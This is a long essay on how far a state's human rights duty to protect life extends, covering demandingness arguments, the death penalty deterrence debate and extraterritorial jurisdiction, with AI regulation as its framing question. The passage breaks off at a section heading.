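# Must a state prevent every death it could prevent? The limits of the duty to protect life, and what they mean for regulating AI

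## The duty to protect life and the objection that it has no end

Under international human rights law, a state has two duties concerning life. The duty not to kill, or negative obligation, forbids it to take life arbitrarily through its own agents, such as police officers and soldiers. The duty to protect life, or positive obligation, requires it to take steps against threats to life, including threats it did not create, such as a violent husband, a badly run chemical plant or an epidemic. Hardly any human rights lawyer denies that states have the duty to protect life, but how much it requires of them is far less settled.

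In 2023 Cecil Abungu argued on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where people discuss how to do the most good, that the United States might be violating the right to life by failing to regulate artificial intelligence, since advanced AI could kill people on a vast scale. One reader replied that such an obligation would be very onerous, and asked whether the United States must prevent every death in the world that it could. The reader added that it was no surprise that the US government rejects several of the argument's premises.

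People die every year of malaria, in car crashes and in house fires. Governments know roughly how many, and for most of these deaths someone can name a measure that would have made them less likely. If a state must act on AI because AI may foreseeably kill people, it seems that it must also act on all these other causes of death.

### Who owes the two duties

The treaty at issue in the exchange is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966, which had 174 member states in 2024. The United States ratified it in 1992. Article 6 provides that nobody may be arbitrarily deprived of life and that the right to life "shall be protected by law". The European and American human rights conventions and the African Charter also guarantee the right to life, and the bodies that interpret them have found that they too require states both to refrain from taking life arbitrarily and to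 protect it. Because all these treaties bind states, a company whose product kills its customers does not breach the Covenant, but the state may have breached it by doing too little about the company.

*Positive Obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights* (Stoyanova, 2023) gives two reasons why states should carry the burden of protecting people. Public institutions hold power and claim the legitimate use of force, so they can protect people as well as oppress them. They can also spread the costs of protection over a whole political community, in a way that treats its members as equals and that they can influence through democratic politics.

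In European law, the duty to protect life is newer than the duty not to take it. The governments that negotiated the European Convention after the Second World War mainly wanted a safeguard against totalitarian rule, which meant limits on what a state could do to people. In the late 1960s the European Court of Human Rights began to find that states also had to act. It relied on the Convention's requirement that states "secure" rights, and on the principle that rights should be practical and effective. It has since applied these positive obligations to road safety, domestic violence, natural disasters and failures in hospitals.

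The two duties also differ in structure. A state meets the duty not to kill by not killing, but it can usually meet the duty to protect life in several ways. If a man threatens his former wife, the police may arrest him, a court may order him to keep away, or the authorities may find her a safe place to live. Failing to do any one of these is therefore not a breach in itself. Stoyanova adds that a state leaves an enormous number of things undone at any moment, and that it would be absurd to hold it responsible for each of them. An omission matters in law only where the state had an obligation to act. Defining that obligation therefore includes saying where it stops.

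### The wording of the duty and its authority

The fullest statement of both duties under the Covenant is *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018 by the Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor how states carry out the Covenant. A general comment sets out how the Committee interprets a provision. *Giving Meaning and Effect to Human Rights*, an account of the Committee's work, says these comments address recurring legal issues rather than any particular state. The Committee takes several rounds of public input on a draft and debates the text in open session.

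A general comment is not formally binding. Its influence depends largely on how courts and governments treat it, and the practice of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, has varied. Sanchez Borjas (2025) discusses three cases in *The ICJ Climate Change Advisory Opinion and the UN Treaty Bodies*. In Diallo, which concerned a man detained and expelled by the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the judges gave the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant "great weight" but said they did not have to follow it. In Qatar v United Arab Emirates, they carefully considered the view of the UN committee on racial discrimination, then departed from it. In their 2025 opinion on climate change, they relied on such committees to explain how climate change affects the right to life, among other rights, and did not offer their own interpretation.

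Sanchez Borjas reads the 2025 opinion as a shift towards treating these pronouncements as authoritative. That may be right, but the judges used them to establish that climate change can impair the enjoyment of rights, which is a separate question from how much a state must spend to prevent a death. The safest view is that a state may disagree with the Committee if it has a good legal argument.

In paragraph 7 of the comment, the Human Rights Committee says that states must refrain from conduct that results in arbitrary deprivation of life, and must also "exercise due diligence" to protect people from killings by persons or entities for whose conduct the state is not responsible. For the second duty, the Committee cites Osman v United Kingdom, a 1998 European judgment on what police must do about a threat to a particular person. Both duties extend to reasonably foreseeable threats, meaning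 those the state knew of or should have known of at the time. A state may violate these duties even if nobody dies.

Paragraph 18 alarms critics. In it, the Committee interprets "protected by law" as obliging states to adopt any appropriate laws or other measures "to protect life from all reasonably foreseeable threats", including private ones. Read alone, the word "all" seems to leave nothing out. Paragraph 21 describes a much more limited obligation to take "reasonable, positive measures that do not impose disproportionate burdens" on the state. The Committee cites a judgment of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights for this limit.

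An obvious reply to the reader on the forum is to read paragraph 18 in light of paragraph 21, so that the state must attend to every foreseeable threat but need only take reasonable measures against it. The limit in paragraph 21, however, concerns threats from private persons and entities, not from mosquitoes or floods. In paragraph 26 the Committee extends the duty to general conditions in society that threaten life, including traffic accidents, tuberculosis, malaria, hunger and homelessness, and there it refers only to "appropriate measures". These are the causes of death that make the duty look endless, so it matters what "appropriate" means. It would be odd if a state could plead a disproportionate burden when criminals threaten people's lives but not when malaria does. The better reading therefore applies the same limit to both, although the Committee does not say so.

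### Due diligence

Due diligence requires a state to make reasonable efforts, not to guarantee the result. The Committee uses the term without defining it, but the International Court of Justice gave a fuller account in its climate opinion of July 2025. The Court held that an obligation to prevent harm is "one of conduct and not one of result". Under that obligation, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it to prevent the harm as far as possible.

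In practice this means assessing risks, taking account of scientific and technological information, and adopting suitable measures, including precautionary ones if necessary. If other states may be harmed, it can also mean notifying and consulting them. Besides passing laws, the state must show some vigilance in enforcing them. The standard it must meet depends on its capabilities and the nature of the risk. The International Court of Justice considered the standard stringent for harm to the climate, because the science establishing the danger is beyond dispute.

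It is reasonable to apply the judges' formula to the right to life, because they took its core from their 2007 judgment on the duty to prevent genocide, where lives were at stake. Some caution is still needed, because here the judges were describing a duty to prevent environmental damage.

A death therefore does not in itself prove that the state broke its duty. Suppose a government inspects its dams, repairs the weak ones and warns the villages downstream, but a dam then bursts for a reason no engineer had suspected. The government has exercised due diligence, even though people have drowned. A government that never inspected its dams may be in breach even if none of them bursts.

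This corrects one misunderstanding behind the objection, that the state must actually keep everyone alive. The objection remains, however, because a state can always inspect dams more often, and someone has to decide how much effort is reasonable.

### The objection in steps

Stated as an argument, the objection runs as follows.

1. A state must prevent every death that it can foresee and could prevent.
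2. Nearly all premature deaths are foreseeable, at least as statistics.
3. Nearly all premature deaths are preventable at some cost.
4. A state must therefore prevent nearly all premature deaths.
5. No state can have a duty of that size.
6. The claim in step 1 is therefore false.

The word "premature" is there because everyone dies eventually, so preventing a death only postpones it. The Human Rights Committee likewise refers to acts and omissions that may be expected to cause "unnatural or premature death". The Committee also comes close to supplying step 1, since its definition of deprivation of life includes "foreseeable and preventable life-terminating harm or injury" caused by an omission.

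Step 2 relies on a statistical sense of "foreseeable". A transport ministry can forecast fairly well how many people will die on the roads next year, but it cannot name them. It is debatable whether such knowledge should trigger a duty. Step 3 is plausible if "at some cost" means any cost at all, but that also makes it a weak claim. To prevent many of these deaths, the state would have to close a road, put a hospital in every village or post a police officer outside every troubled home.

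The argument is valid, but it counts only against step 1 as worded and gives no reason to reject a more modest duty. How much more modest that duty must be depends on why one accepts step 5, and people who raise the objection can accept that step for quite different reasons.

Some who make this objection mean that the duty is impossible to meet. A state may be able to prevent either of two deaths but not both. For example, a health ministry with money for one dialysis unit can put it in the north of the country or in the south, and patients will die in the region that goes without. Under step 1, the ministry does wrong whatever it chooses. If nobody can have a duty to do what they are unable to do, step 1 must be false. But the state could still have a duty to prevent as many deaths as it can, which would also use up its whole budget.

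A different objection is that the duty is too burdensome even where the state could meet it. A government could bring road deaths close to zero by limiting all traffic to walking pace. It has the police to enforce such a limit, yet almost nobody thinks it must impose one. But anyone who objects that a measure is too burdensome accepts, at least tacitly, that some lighter burden would have been fair, so the disagreement is about how large a burden the duty can justify.

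The objection can also be that the duty crowds out everything else a state is for. States run schools and courts, keep up parks and museums, and leave people free to climb mountains or drink too much. Even a state rich enough to pay for total protection might have to watch and restrain its citizens to provide it. Stoyanova takes this worry seriously. She calls the impact of positive obligations "potentially boundless" because the modern state regulates so much of life that one can nearly always point to something it could have done to make an injury less likely. Protection also works through coercion. She wrote the book while governments were restricting liberty on a massive scale to save lives from COVID-19, and was disturbed that many people thought it unscientific and uncompassionate to debate the limits of state power.

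Stoyanova also points to the paradox that the more a state does to protect people, the more likely it is that someone can hold it responsible for not doing enough. If courts judged states this way without limit, a cautious government might prefer not to start protecting people at all.

### Denying the duty or qualifying it

One response is to accept the argument and conclude that states have only the duty not to kill. This position is attractive because a state can meet that duty to all its citizens at once, so its obligations to them rarely compete for money, and because it gives officials no excuse to supervise everybody's life. But it fits badly with Article 6, which requires protection by law as well as forbidding arbitrary killing. It also implies that police officers with a free patrol car and good evidence that a man is about to murder a witness would violate nobody's right to life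 by staying at the station.

Limiting the duty to a duty not to kill would not remove the problem of cost either. The Human Rights Committee expects states to keep their agents from killing arbitrarily by training police, planning their operations to reduce the danger to life, equipping them with less lethal weapons and investigating the deaths they cause. A government could always spend more on these measures, so it would still have to decide how much is enough.

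The other response is to keep the duty to protect life and reject step 1 as too broad. The Committee does this when it asks for reasonable measures and rules out disproportionate burdens. The danger is that "reasonable" just means wherever a court happens to stop. In 1988 the European Court expressly declined to develop a general theory of positive obligations, and Stoyanova reports that critics have found its approach incoherent or even arbitrary. She thinks the judgments do contain usable limits, which she groups under the state's knowledge, causation and reasonableness. Such limits answer the objection only if each rests on some reason besides the wish to keep the duty small.

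Lawyers and philosophers have proposed five conditions that together would replace step 1. The person in danger must have a link with the state, which lawyers call jurisdiction and which usually comes from territory or control. The threat must be one the state knew of, or should have known of, at the time. The measure the state failed to take must have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. The state must have had the means to take it, given the other demands on its money and staff. Finally, the burden on the state, or on other people's rights, must not be too great for the protection gained. The state is at fault for not preventing a death only if all five conditions are met, so a government can admit that it foresaw a death and still deny that it had a duty to prevent it.

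## Can a state complain that morality asks too much of it?

The last of these conditions, that the burden must not be too great, resembles what philosophers call the demandingness objection, which holds that a moral principle is mistaken if it requires too much of those bound by it. Philosophers usually raise this objection on behalf of private people, but someone who says that no state could have a duty to prevent every foreseeable death is raising it on behalf of a government. The usual reasons for sparing people heavy moral burdens depend on their having their own lives to lead, and a state has no such life.

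### The drowning child

The objection became prominent as a reply to Peter Singer's article *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), written while millions of refugees from East Bengal were short of food and shelter. Singer imagines walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. He thinks he ought to wade in, because muddying his clothes matters very little next to the child's death. He explains this judgment by the principle that people ought to prevent something bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance.

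The principle makes no exception for distance, or for the thousands of other people who could also help. Somebody in London who can save a refugee by going without a new coat is in the same position as the walker at the pond. The same reasoning applies to each further donation, until giving more would cause the donor or the donor's dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer also offers a weaker version, under which people must give up only what has no moral significance. He thought that even this would greatly change how people in rich countries live.

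This is more careful than step 1 of the objection, which set no limit on how much must be sacrificed, though Singer's limit is very high. He judged governments by the same standard. Britain had given £14.75 million for the refugees, while it expected its share of the unrecoverable cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, to reach £440 million. A private donor might answer Singer by pointing to a family and a career, but it is hard to see what the Treasury could have pointed to that was its own in the same way.

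### Three defences of the private person

In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed that people have a prerogative to give their own interests extra weight, up to a limit. If a woman may count her own losses at ten times their size, for example, she may refuse a sacrifice that would spare a stranger a loss five times as great as hers, but not one that would spare a loss twenty times as great. Scheffler does not fix the number. He allows some extra weight because people naturally care about their own projects and attachments far more than an impartial observer would, and he thinks a morality for human beings should reflect this.

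If a government had such a prerogative, it is unclear whose losses it could multiply. A minister who counted her own interests ten times over in deciding where to build a hospital would be corrupt. The government might instead give extra weight to the losses of taxpayers, but the people whom the hospital would save are mostly taxpayers too. When a state raises a tax to pay for ambulances, it stands between two groups of its own people, and Scheffler's argument gives it no reason to prefer either. (Whether it may prefer its own people to foreigners is a separate matter.)

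Liam Murphy objects to Singer's demand more for its unfairness than for its size. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he treats helping others as a joint project in which nobody has to sacrifice more than they would if everyone did their part. If 2% of every well-off person's income would end a famine, each owes 2%, even if most of them give nothing. Awkwardly, this also implies that if two children are drowning near two adults and one adult walks away, the other has done their fair share after saving one child, even though the second would be just as easy to save.

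States can use Murphy's argument against one another. A country that has taken in many refugees can fairly say that its neighbours should take some. The argument helps a state much less at home, because there is usually no second government to do the rest. A state can also make shirkers pay, which Murphy's conscientious donor cannot do. Within a country, then, fairness mainly affects how the state should divide the cost of protecting people, and is rarely a reason to protect fewer of them.

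Garrett Cullity argues in *The Moral Demands of Affluence* (2004) that saving a stranger's life is worthwhile largely because the stranger can then have friends, bring up children and do other things worth doing for their own sake. If it were wrong to live like that while others were in need, the stranger's interest in doing so would be a poor reason to help. But it is plainly a good reason, so living like that cannot be wrong in general. Cullity does not think this excuses every luxury, since people could replace many of the things they buy with cheaper ones and lose little.

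Of the three defences, this one applies best to a state, although it does so through the citizens, since a state has no friendships or hobbies of its own. If a state closed the schools, banned swimming and took all income above subsistence to prevent deaths, it would destroy much of what people want to stay alive for. Cullity's argument therefore gives a reason for the worry that an unlimited duty to protect life would crowd out everything else a state does, although it would have done little to justify building Concorde.

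### Why officials have less room to refuse

In *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*, Robert Goodin uses the contrast between persons and states to argue for utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one that produces the most welfare overall. Critics often call utilitarianism cold because it tells a father to treat his daughter's welfare as no more important than anyone else's. Goodin replies that this impartiality looks like a vice in a father but is a virtue in an official. People want the health minister to be impersonal, and would be alarmed if she let personal affection guide her decisions. Officials also tend to know people only as statistics, so they have to act through general policies, and adding up gains and losses in welfare is a natural way to choose among those policies.

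Goodin also accepts some of the excuses that people acting alone give for not doing the right thing. But *The state as a moral agent* (Goodin, 1995) argues that the excuse for isolated individuals permits, and perhaps requires, coordinated action in which each person may have to play a part. Suppose a river floods a town every few years. No householder is to blame for failing to build a flood wall, because nobody could build it alone. The town therefore needs an authority that can build the wall and charge everyone for it. The state cannot use each citizen's excuse, and that excuse may even be a reason to have a state.

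A state run on Goodin's lines need not spend everything it has on preventing deaths. A utilitarian official also counts education, leisure and freedom from high taxes as welfare, and stops paying for flood walls once the money would do more good elsewhere. This limit comes from people's other needs rather than the state's own comfort. The theory's weakness is that a small convenience to enough people may outweigh a death, and someone who believes in a right to life will question what the right protects if that is so.

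A more recent question is whether an obligation can ask too much of an organised group, such as a company, a charity or a state. Stephanie Collins (2020) argues in *How Much Can We Ask of Collective Agents?* that it cannot. She considers and rejects two ways in which it might: carrying out the obligation could ask too much of the group's members, or it could frustrate deep preferences that the group is permitted to have, much as a life of constant giving frustrates a person's deepest plans. She thinks complaints that an obligation is too demanding for a group are really complaints that the group is unable to fulfil it, or that fulfilling it would burden third parties.

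A small country might spend heavily on keeping its language alive, and have to stop in order to pay for better hospitals. The language project matters because people care about speaking, reading and handing on the language, not because the country itself cherishes it. If nobody cared, the ministry responsible would have no grievance of its own. The case supports Collins on deep preferences, but I would be slower than Collins to dismiss the costs to members.

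Raising taxes to pay for hospitals takes money from particular people. If citizens are members of the state, this is a cost to its members. If the state is only the government and its staff, the same citizens are third parties, and Collins's own account allows for their complaint. Either way, the complaint belongs to the citizens, and a government that makes it is speaking for them.

Collins and Lawford-Smith had earlier argued, in *Collectives' and Individuals' Obligations* (2015), for parity between groups and individuals in duties such as keeping promises, avoiding harm and helping those in need. The later article is consistent with this if we distinguish a group's duties from its excuses, since a state can owe help just as a person can without having a person's reasons for refusing it.

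### Killing and letting die when the agent is a government

A government could still escape most of the burden if its only duty were not to kill. That position requires a moral difference between killing people and letting them die. *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?* (Sunstein and Vermeule, 2006) argues that this difference does not hold for governments, even if it holds for individuals. It applies the argument to the death penalty and concludes that a state may be morally obliged to execute murderers if doing so prevents enough murders, which many people who oppose killing find appalling.

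Sunstein and Vermeule argue that a government always has some policy in force. If a court refuses to stop a factory from polluting a neighbour's air, it has in effect given the factory a right to pollute. They apply the same reasoning to murder. Suppose officials can choose between two packages of measures. Package A contains prison sentences, life without parole and programmes to prevent reoffending, and Package B adds the death penalty. Choosing A, or leaving it in place, is as much a decision as choosing B. If B would lead to fewer murders, officials who choose A have chosen the policy that leads to more murders. Sunstein and Vermeule imagine an absolute monarch who defines homicide and sets the penalties for it, but claims a private person's freedom not to get involved when her subjects kill one another.

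Sunstein and Vermeule give three reasons why the distinction between harming and failing to help might hold for individuals. People who harm others usually show worse character than people who fail to help. A general duty to help would also leave people little freedom. And a legal system could hardly assess everything each person had left undone, especially since someone who neglects a stranger may be busy looking after a child. Sunstein and Vermeule think these reasons lose their force for officials. A police chief cannot complain of lost liberty when citizens ask for action against domestic violence, and officials' character has little to do with whether a policy is good.

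Sunstein and Vermeule dismiss the practical reason too quickly, however. As Stoyanova observed, a state leaves far more undone than any person does, so sorting its culpable omissions from the rest is even harder. Sunstein and Vermeule themselves say American courts are reluctant to hold governments liable for failing to prevent private violence because judges have limited capacity. That is a reason for courts to be cautious about what they enforce, but it does not show that the omissions are innocent.

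The most striking estimate available at the time was that each execution prevented eighteen murders. Sunstein and Vermeule argue that if this was right, a state that refused to execute murderers was condemning a larger number of innocent people to death, and the death penalty was obligatory. They regard the habit of ignoring such deaths as a failure of thinking, even though these were what economists call statistical lives, meaning that nobody could name the victims in advance. They expect even many people who believe killing is wrong regardless of its consequences to agree, because most philosophers who hold that view allow exceptions when enough lives are at stake.

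### Aiming at a death

Carol Steiker, a legal scholar who opposes the death penalty, replied in the same issue of the *Stanford Law Review* with *No, Capital Punishment is Not Morally Required* (Steiker, 2005). She accepts that governments have special moral duties but denies that this makes an execution equivalent to a murder that the state failed to deter. To treat them as equivalent, she argues, Sunstein and Vermeule have to give up both the difference between acts and omissions and the difference between killing on purpose and causing death recklessly, or even knowingly. An execution fails if the prisoner survives, whereas a legislature that chooses life imprisonment may know that more murders will follow but would be delighted if none did.

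Steiker adds that an execution is a punishment, and punishments can be unjust in ways of their own. They can be out of proportion to the crime, fall unequally on different groups or violate the dignity of the person punished. She also doubts that the argument can be limited to executing murderers. If only the number of deaths matters, a state might have to punish an offender's innocent relatives, or execute drunk drivers, when doing so would save enough lives.

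Sunstein and Vermeule foresaw part of this. They reply that a policy of convicting innocent people would have to be secret, would probably not stay secret, and would weaken deterrence, because people have little reason to obey the law if the innocent are executed too. They concede that if torturing one torturer would prevent eighteen other acts of torture, the case for banning torture by the state would be much weaker, although abuse and bad judgement by officials might still justify a ban.

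Blumenson (2007), in *Killing in Good Conscience*, argues that this concession shows what is wrong with the whole approach. The same logic would justify any injustice by a state that promised to reduce similar injustices overall, and Blumenson notes that people had recently used such arguments to defend torture and detention without trial. If a state may violate a right whenever doing so would prevent more violations, the right offers little protection to the person the state wants to sacrifice.

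Steiker and Blumenson seem to me to have the better of this exchange, but their replies leave the duty to protect life standing.

A state can be forbidden to kill one person to save eighteen and still be required to spend money to save eighteen. The state does not aim at anyone's death or punish anyone when it funds ambulances. So one can reject compulsory executions and still agree with Sunstein and Vermeule that a government is accountable for the deaths it chooses not to prevent.

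Nor does their argument make every such death a wrong. They say themselves that rejecting the distinction between acts and omissions "only begins the analysis". A large road-building project will predictably kill some of its workers, and it may still be acceptable because the benefits are greater than the costs. Their best examples also involve private wrongdoing under rules that the state has written. Nobody has written rules for mosquitoes. The point about choosing between policies still covers malaria, since a health budget without bed nets is a budget that somebody approved, but it shows only that the government made a choice, and the choice may have been reasonable. (Dangers that the state itself created raise further issues of causation.)

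### What became of the deterrence evidence

The figure of eighteen came from a study of 3,054 American counties between 1977 and 1996. Other studies that Sunstein and Vermeule cited estimated that each execution prevented fourteen, five or three murders. One study found that the national effect came entirely from six states, and that the death penalty had increased the murder rate in thirteen states that executed few people. Sunstein and Vermeule asked readers to assume that deterrence was real, without vouching for any of these findings. They also argued that a significant possibility of saving many lives should count even while the evidence is disputed.

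The economists John Donohue and Justin Wolfers re-examined the studies and found that small changes in method produced very different results. In their response, Sunstein and Vermeule acknowledged that they did not know whether anyone had shown deterrence. In 2008 Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court nevertheless cited their article as support for a deterrent effect. Sunstein and Wolfers then wrote a newspaper article, *A Death Penalty Puzzle*, to correct the record. It said that the data do not establish that the death penalty deters murder, but do not rule it out either.

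An expert committee went further in the National Research Council's *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* (2012). It concluded that the research could not show whether executions reduce murders, increase them or make no difference, and recommended against using these studies to guide policy. None of the studies had considered how severe the alternative prison sentences were. Many also assumed that potential murderers respond to the actual risk of execution, which even a well-informed researcher would struggle to calculate. Only 15% of the people sentenced to death since 1976 had been executed.

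Later work has not supported the estimate. Oliphant (2022), in *Estimating the effect of death penalty moratoriums on homicide rates*, compared four states that had suspended executions (Illinois, New Jersey, Washington and Pennsylvania) with synthetic controls. Each control was a weighted mixture of other states, built to resemble the state before its moratorium. Homicides fell slightly in all four states, by amounts too small to distinguish from chance. This does not refute Sunstein and Vermeule's argument, which was always conditional. But even a state that accepts everything they say about omissions cannot have a duty to execute people when the evidence does not show whether executions raise or lower the number of homicides.

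### Does the burden limit the right or override it?

Human rights theorists also limit what a state must do by asking whether a right can exist if the corresponding duty is impossible or excessively burdensome. Maurice Cranston argued for a strict test in *Human Rights, Real and Supposed* (1967), which attacked the inclusion of social and economic rights, such as paid holidays, in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He argued that nobody can have a right to what it is impossible to provide, and that most governments in Asia and Africa were too poor to provide such things. Civil and political rights passed his test easily because they mostly just required governments to restrain themselves.

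The right to life falls partly on each side of that line. It is a classic civil right, yet the Human Rights Committee extends it to protection from diseases such as tuberculosis. Cranston himself called fire engines and ambulances essential services, unlike fun fairs and holiday camps, but these essential services also cost money.

Henry Shue attacked the line in *Basic Rights* (1980), arguing that even a right not to be assaulted is worth little without police, courts and taxes to pay for them. He held that every basic right creates duties not to deprive people of what it protects, to stop others from depriving them of it, and to help those who have been deprived. He thought these duties had limits. People are entitled to guarantees against ordinary, serious threats that society can do something about, but not against every conceivable threat, or against those nobody can eliminate, such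 as eventual illness and death. In *Mediating Duties* (1988), he argued that institutions make such duties bearable by dividing up the work, so that people can help strangers and still have time for their own lives.

Onora O'Neill worries about who has to do this work. A right not to be killed binds everyone, and a victim knows whom to accuse. In *Towards Justice and Virtue* (1996), she argues that a right to food or medical care is different, because until some institution assigns the task of providing food, a hungry person cannot say who has failed to provide it. Treaties such as the Covenant partly meet this difficulty by assigning duties to states. But O'Neill has also pointed out that some states are too weak to carry out these duties, so assigning them does not ensure that people are fed. On her view, what people can claim depends partly on what the state is able to do, while Shue treats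 a state's inability as a reason to build better institutions. The two positions are compatible, since a government that cannot run ambulances today may still have a duty to become able to.

John Tasioulas connects rights and burdens more closely. He argues that a person's interest, however serious, grounds a right only if it is enough to put others under a duty, and that it is not enough if the duty would be impossible or too burdensome to fulfil. Somebody with failing kidneys has an overwhelming interest in a transplant, but that does not give them a right to a healthy neighbour's kidney, because nobody can demand that another person give up an organ.

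Suppose a woman has a stroke and dies on an island with forty inhabitants, a day's sail from the nearest hospital. A helicopter stationed there would have saved her, but everyone agrees it would have cost too much. If the burden on the state is a limit within the right, she had no right to the helicopter and the state violated no right. If the burden is an exception, she did have a right to the helicopter, but the state was justified in overriding it. The state might then owe her family an apology or compensation, as people often do when they break a promise for a good reason.

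Treating the limit as an exception stops governments from feeling comfortable about deaths they decided not to prevent, and requires them to explain those decisions. But it also brings back the original objection in a milder form. Every state would be overriding the rights of nearly everyone who died prematurely, and would owe apologies and compensation on a scale nobody could take seriously.

The view that the limit is part of the right fits the Human Rights Committee's text better, because paragraph 21 makes the limit on burdens part of the obligation. A government could then shrink people's rights by pleading poverty, but two points reduce that danger. First, the right to life can exist everywhere while the measures it requires vary, so Norway may owe its islanders a helicopter while Malawi does not owe one to people on Lake Malawi. Second, a government that relies on the limit can still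 be required to prove that the burden would be excessive, because it, unlike the families, has the budget figures.

Some cases still look more like exceptions. Suppose a state ambulance crew is already on its way to a man with a heart attack when an explosion injures thirty people nearby. The dispatcher diverts the crew and the man dies. The decision may be right, but he had a claim on that ambulance that the islander never had on a helicopter, and his family can reasonably expect more than to be told he was owed nothing.

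## Whose deaths: territory, control and people abroad

The islander and the heart patient both lived in the state whose helicopter or ambulance they needed. The reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked about every death in the world, and most of the world's people have no connection with the United States. Its duty under human rights treaties does not extend to them, because the treaties protect only people within a state's jurisdiction, which requires a link between the person and the state. None of the courts and committees that interpret these treaties holds that a state must protect everyone everywhere, but they disagree about how much of a link is enough.

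A court normally decides first whether the person who died had a link with the state. If there was none, it does not consider what the state could foresee or afford. Under the European Convention, states owe rights to everyone "within their jurisdiction", and under the Covenant to individuals "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", but neither treaty defines jurisdiction.

Two invented cases show how the tests differ. A private company runs a copper smelter in country A, a few kilometres from the border with country B. The fumes drift across and kill about thirty people a year in B, and A's environment ministry has measurements that prove it. In the same year, a drought causes a famine in B. A has full grain stores and a railway to the border, so it could save thousands of people, but it did nothing to cause the famine.

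### Territory and effective control

The United States defends the narrowest reading of the Covenant, under which a state has duties only to people on its own territory. This reading excludes both the smelter's victims and the people who are starving.

The European Court of Human Rights also treats jurisdiction as mainly territorial, but it makes exceptions. A state has jurisdiction abroad if it has effective control of an area, as an occupying army does, or if its agents control a person, as when they arrest someone. In 1999 NATO aircraft bombed the Serbian state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Survivors and relatives of the dead brought a case against Belgium and other European members of NATO. The Court held in Banković (2001) that the victims had not been within those states' jurisdiction, because bombing a city from the air is not the same as controlling it. In Al-Skeini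 (2011) it found that the United Kingdom did have jurisdiction over Iraqi civilians who died in British security operations in Basra, where Britain had taken over some of the work of a government.

A has no soldiers or officials in B, so this test excludes both groups as well. If A occupied B, the famine would become A's responsibility, whoever had caused it.

The people who live near the smelter would still have some protection under international law. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for damage to crops and trees in the state of Washington caused by fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia. But Canada's duty to prevent that damage was to the United States, and the US government had to bring the claim. The International Court of Justice relied on the same duty between states in its climate opinion. If B's government decides not to bring a claim because it wants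 to stay on good terms with A, a widow in B has no claim of her own under this rule. Human rights law would give her one, provided that she comes within A's jurisdiction.

### Direct and reasonably foreseeable impact

The Human Rights Committee uses a wider test. Under paragraph 63 of its general comment, a state has jurisdiction over anyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is under its "power or effective control". This includes people abroad if the state's "military or other activities" affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable manner. The test can cover people the state has never held or governed, so it would probably have covered those killed in Belgrade.

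Paragraph 63 may not cover the smelter, because A's government does not run it. But paragraph 22 requires states to take legislative and other measures so that activities on their territory, including those of companies, are consistent with the right to life when those activities have a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on people elsewhere. That would cover the smelter, and someone would also rely on it against a state whose AI companies endanger people abroad.

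The wording was unsettled during drafting. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record (partial) of the 3401st meeting* (2017) gives the phrase as "direct, significant and foreseeable", with "direct" still in brackets. Christof Heyns, a member, pointed out that the footnote cited the Committee's own observations on the United States, which did not contain those words. Yuval Shany, who was in charge of the draft, agreed and said that they appeared elsewhere only in an earlier paragraph of the same draft. Another member, Sarah Cleveland, worried that readers would take "power or effective control" as a requirement in addition to jurisdiction. Shany proposed adding "i.e." to show that it explained what jurisdiction meant, and the final text has "that is".

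Many governments then criticised the draft in their comments. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3547th meeting* (2018) reports that Austria, the Netherlands, France and Norway compared it with the narrower case law of the European Court. Germany objected to treating impact as a basis for jurisdiction, for instance in rescues at sea, and Canada asked for deference to the sovereignty of the state where the harm occurs. Shany acknowledged that the Committee's approach was "somewhat broader" than the European one, and said the Committee had already applied the Covenant to drones and wiretapping that affected people abroad. The reply to Canada was that more than one state can be responsible for the same violation. The Committee dropped "significant" and put "reasonably" before "foreseeable". The first change probably matters little for the right to life, since any death is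 significant.

Under this test the famine remains outside A's duty, because none of A's activities is starving anyone. One could argue that a government with full grain stores has "power" over whether its hungry neighbours live. The American Civil Liberties Union and other groups proposed wording about a state's capacity to give assistance, and Shany supported it, but the paragraph the Committee adopted does not include it.

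In one situation, distress at sea, the Committee does go beyond harm that a state causes. In 2013 a boat carrying migrants sank in the Mediterranean and more than two hundred people drowned. The boat was in Malta's search and rescue area, but those on board had telephoned the Italian coastguard, and an Italian navy ship was nearby. In 2021 the Committee decided that they had been within Italy's jurisdiction and that Italy had failed to protect their lives by responding too slowly. Italy had not caused the danger, but it had taken their calls, and the law of the sea already required it to help. A has no comparable connection with the famine.

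### Control over the source of the harm

In its 2017 advisory opinion OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights proposed a test for harm that crosses a border. Colombia asked for the opinion because it was worried about the effect of large building projects on the Caribbean Sea. The judges reasoned that the state where an activity takes place is the one able to stop it from causing harm elsewhere. If that state has effective control over the activity, and the activity causes a violation of someone's rights abroad, the victim is under that state's jurisdiction. The judges described jurisdiction over people abroad as exceptional.

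The smelter easily passes this test because A licenses it, can send inspectors and can shut it down. The famine fails the test because it has no source in A.

This test is harder to apply than the territorial one. A judge can usually find out where someone died without hearing the whole case, but to apply the Inter-American test, the judge must form a view about what killed them, which is much of what the parties dispute.

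The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child adopted the test in 2021, when sixteen children complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Argentina, Brazil, France, Germany and Turkey. It accepted that the children were within these states' jurisdiction, wherever they lived, but rejected the complaints because the children had not gone to the national courts first. The Inter-American Court addressed climate change in 2025, in OC-32/25, an opinion that Chile and Colombia had requested. It recognised a right to a healthy climate, called for a heightened standard of due diligence, and said that states have a duty to cooperate, which includes helping poorer countries with money and technology. This duty comes closer to covering the famine than anything in the 2017 test, but it is a duty to work with other governments, which is different from a duty to each of the people they govern.

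### Why the European Court refused

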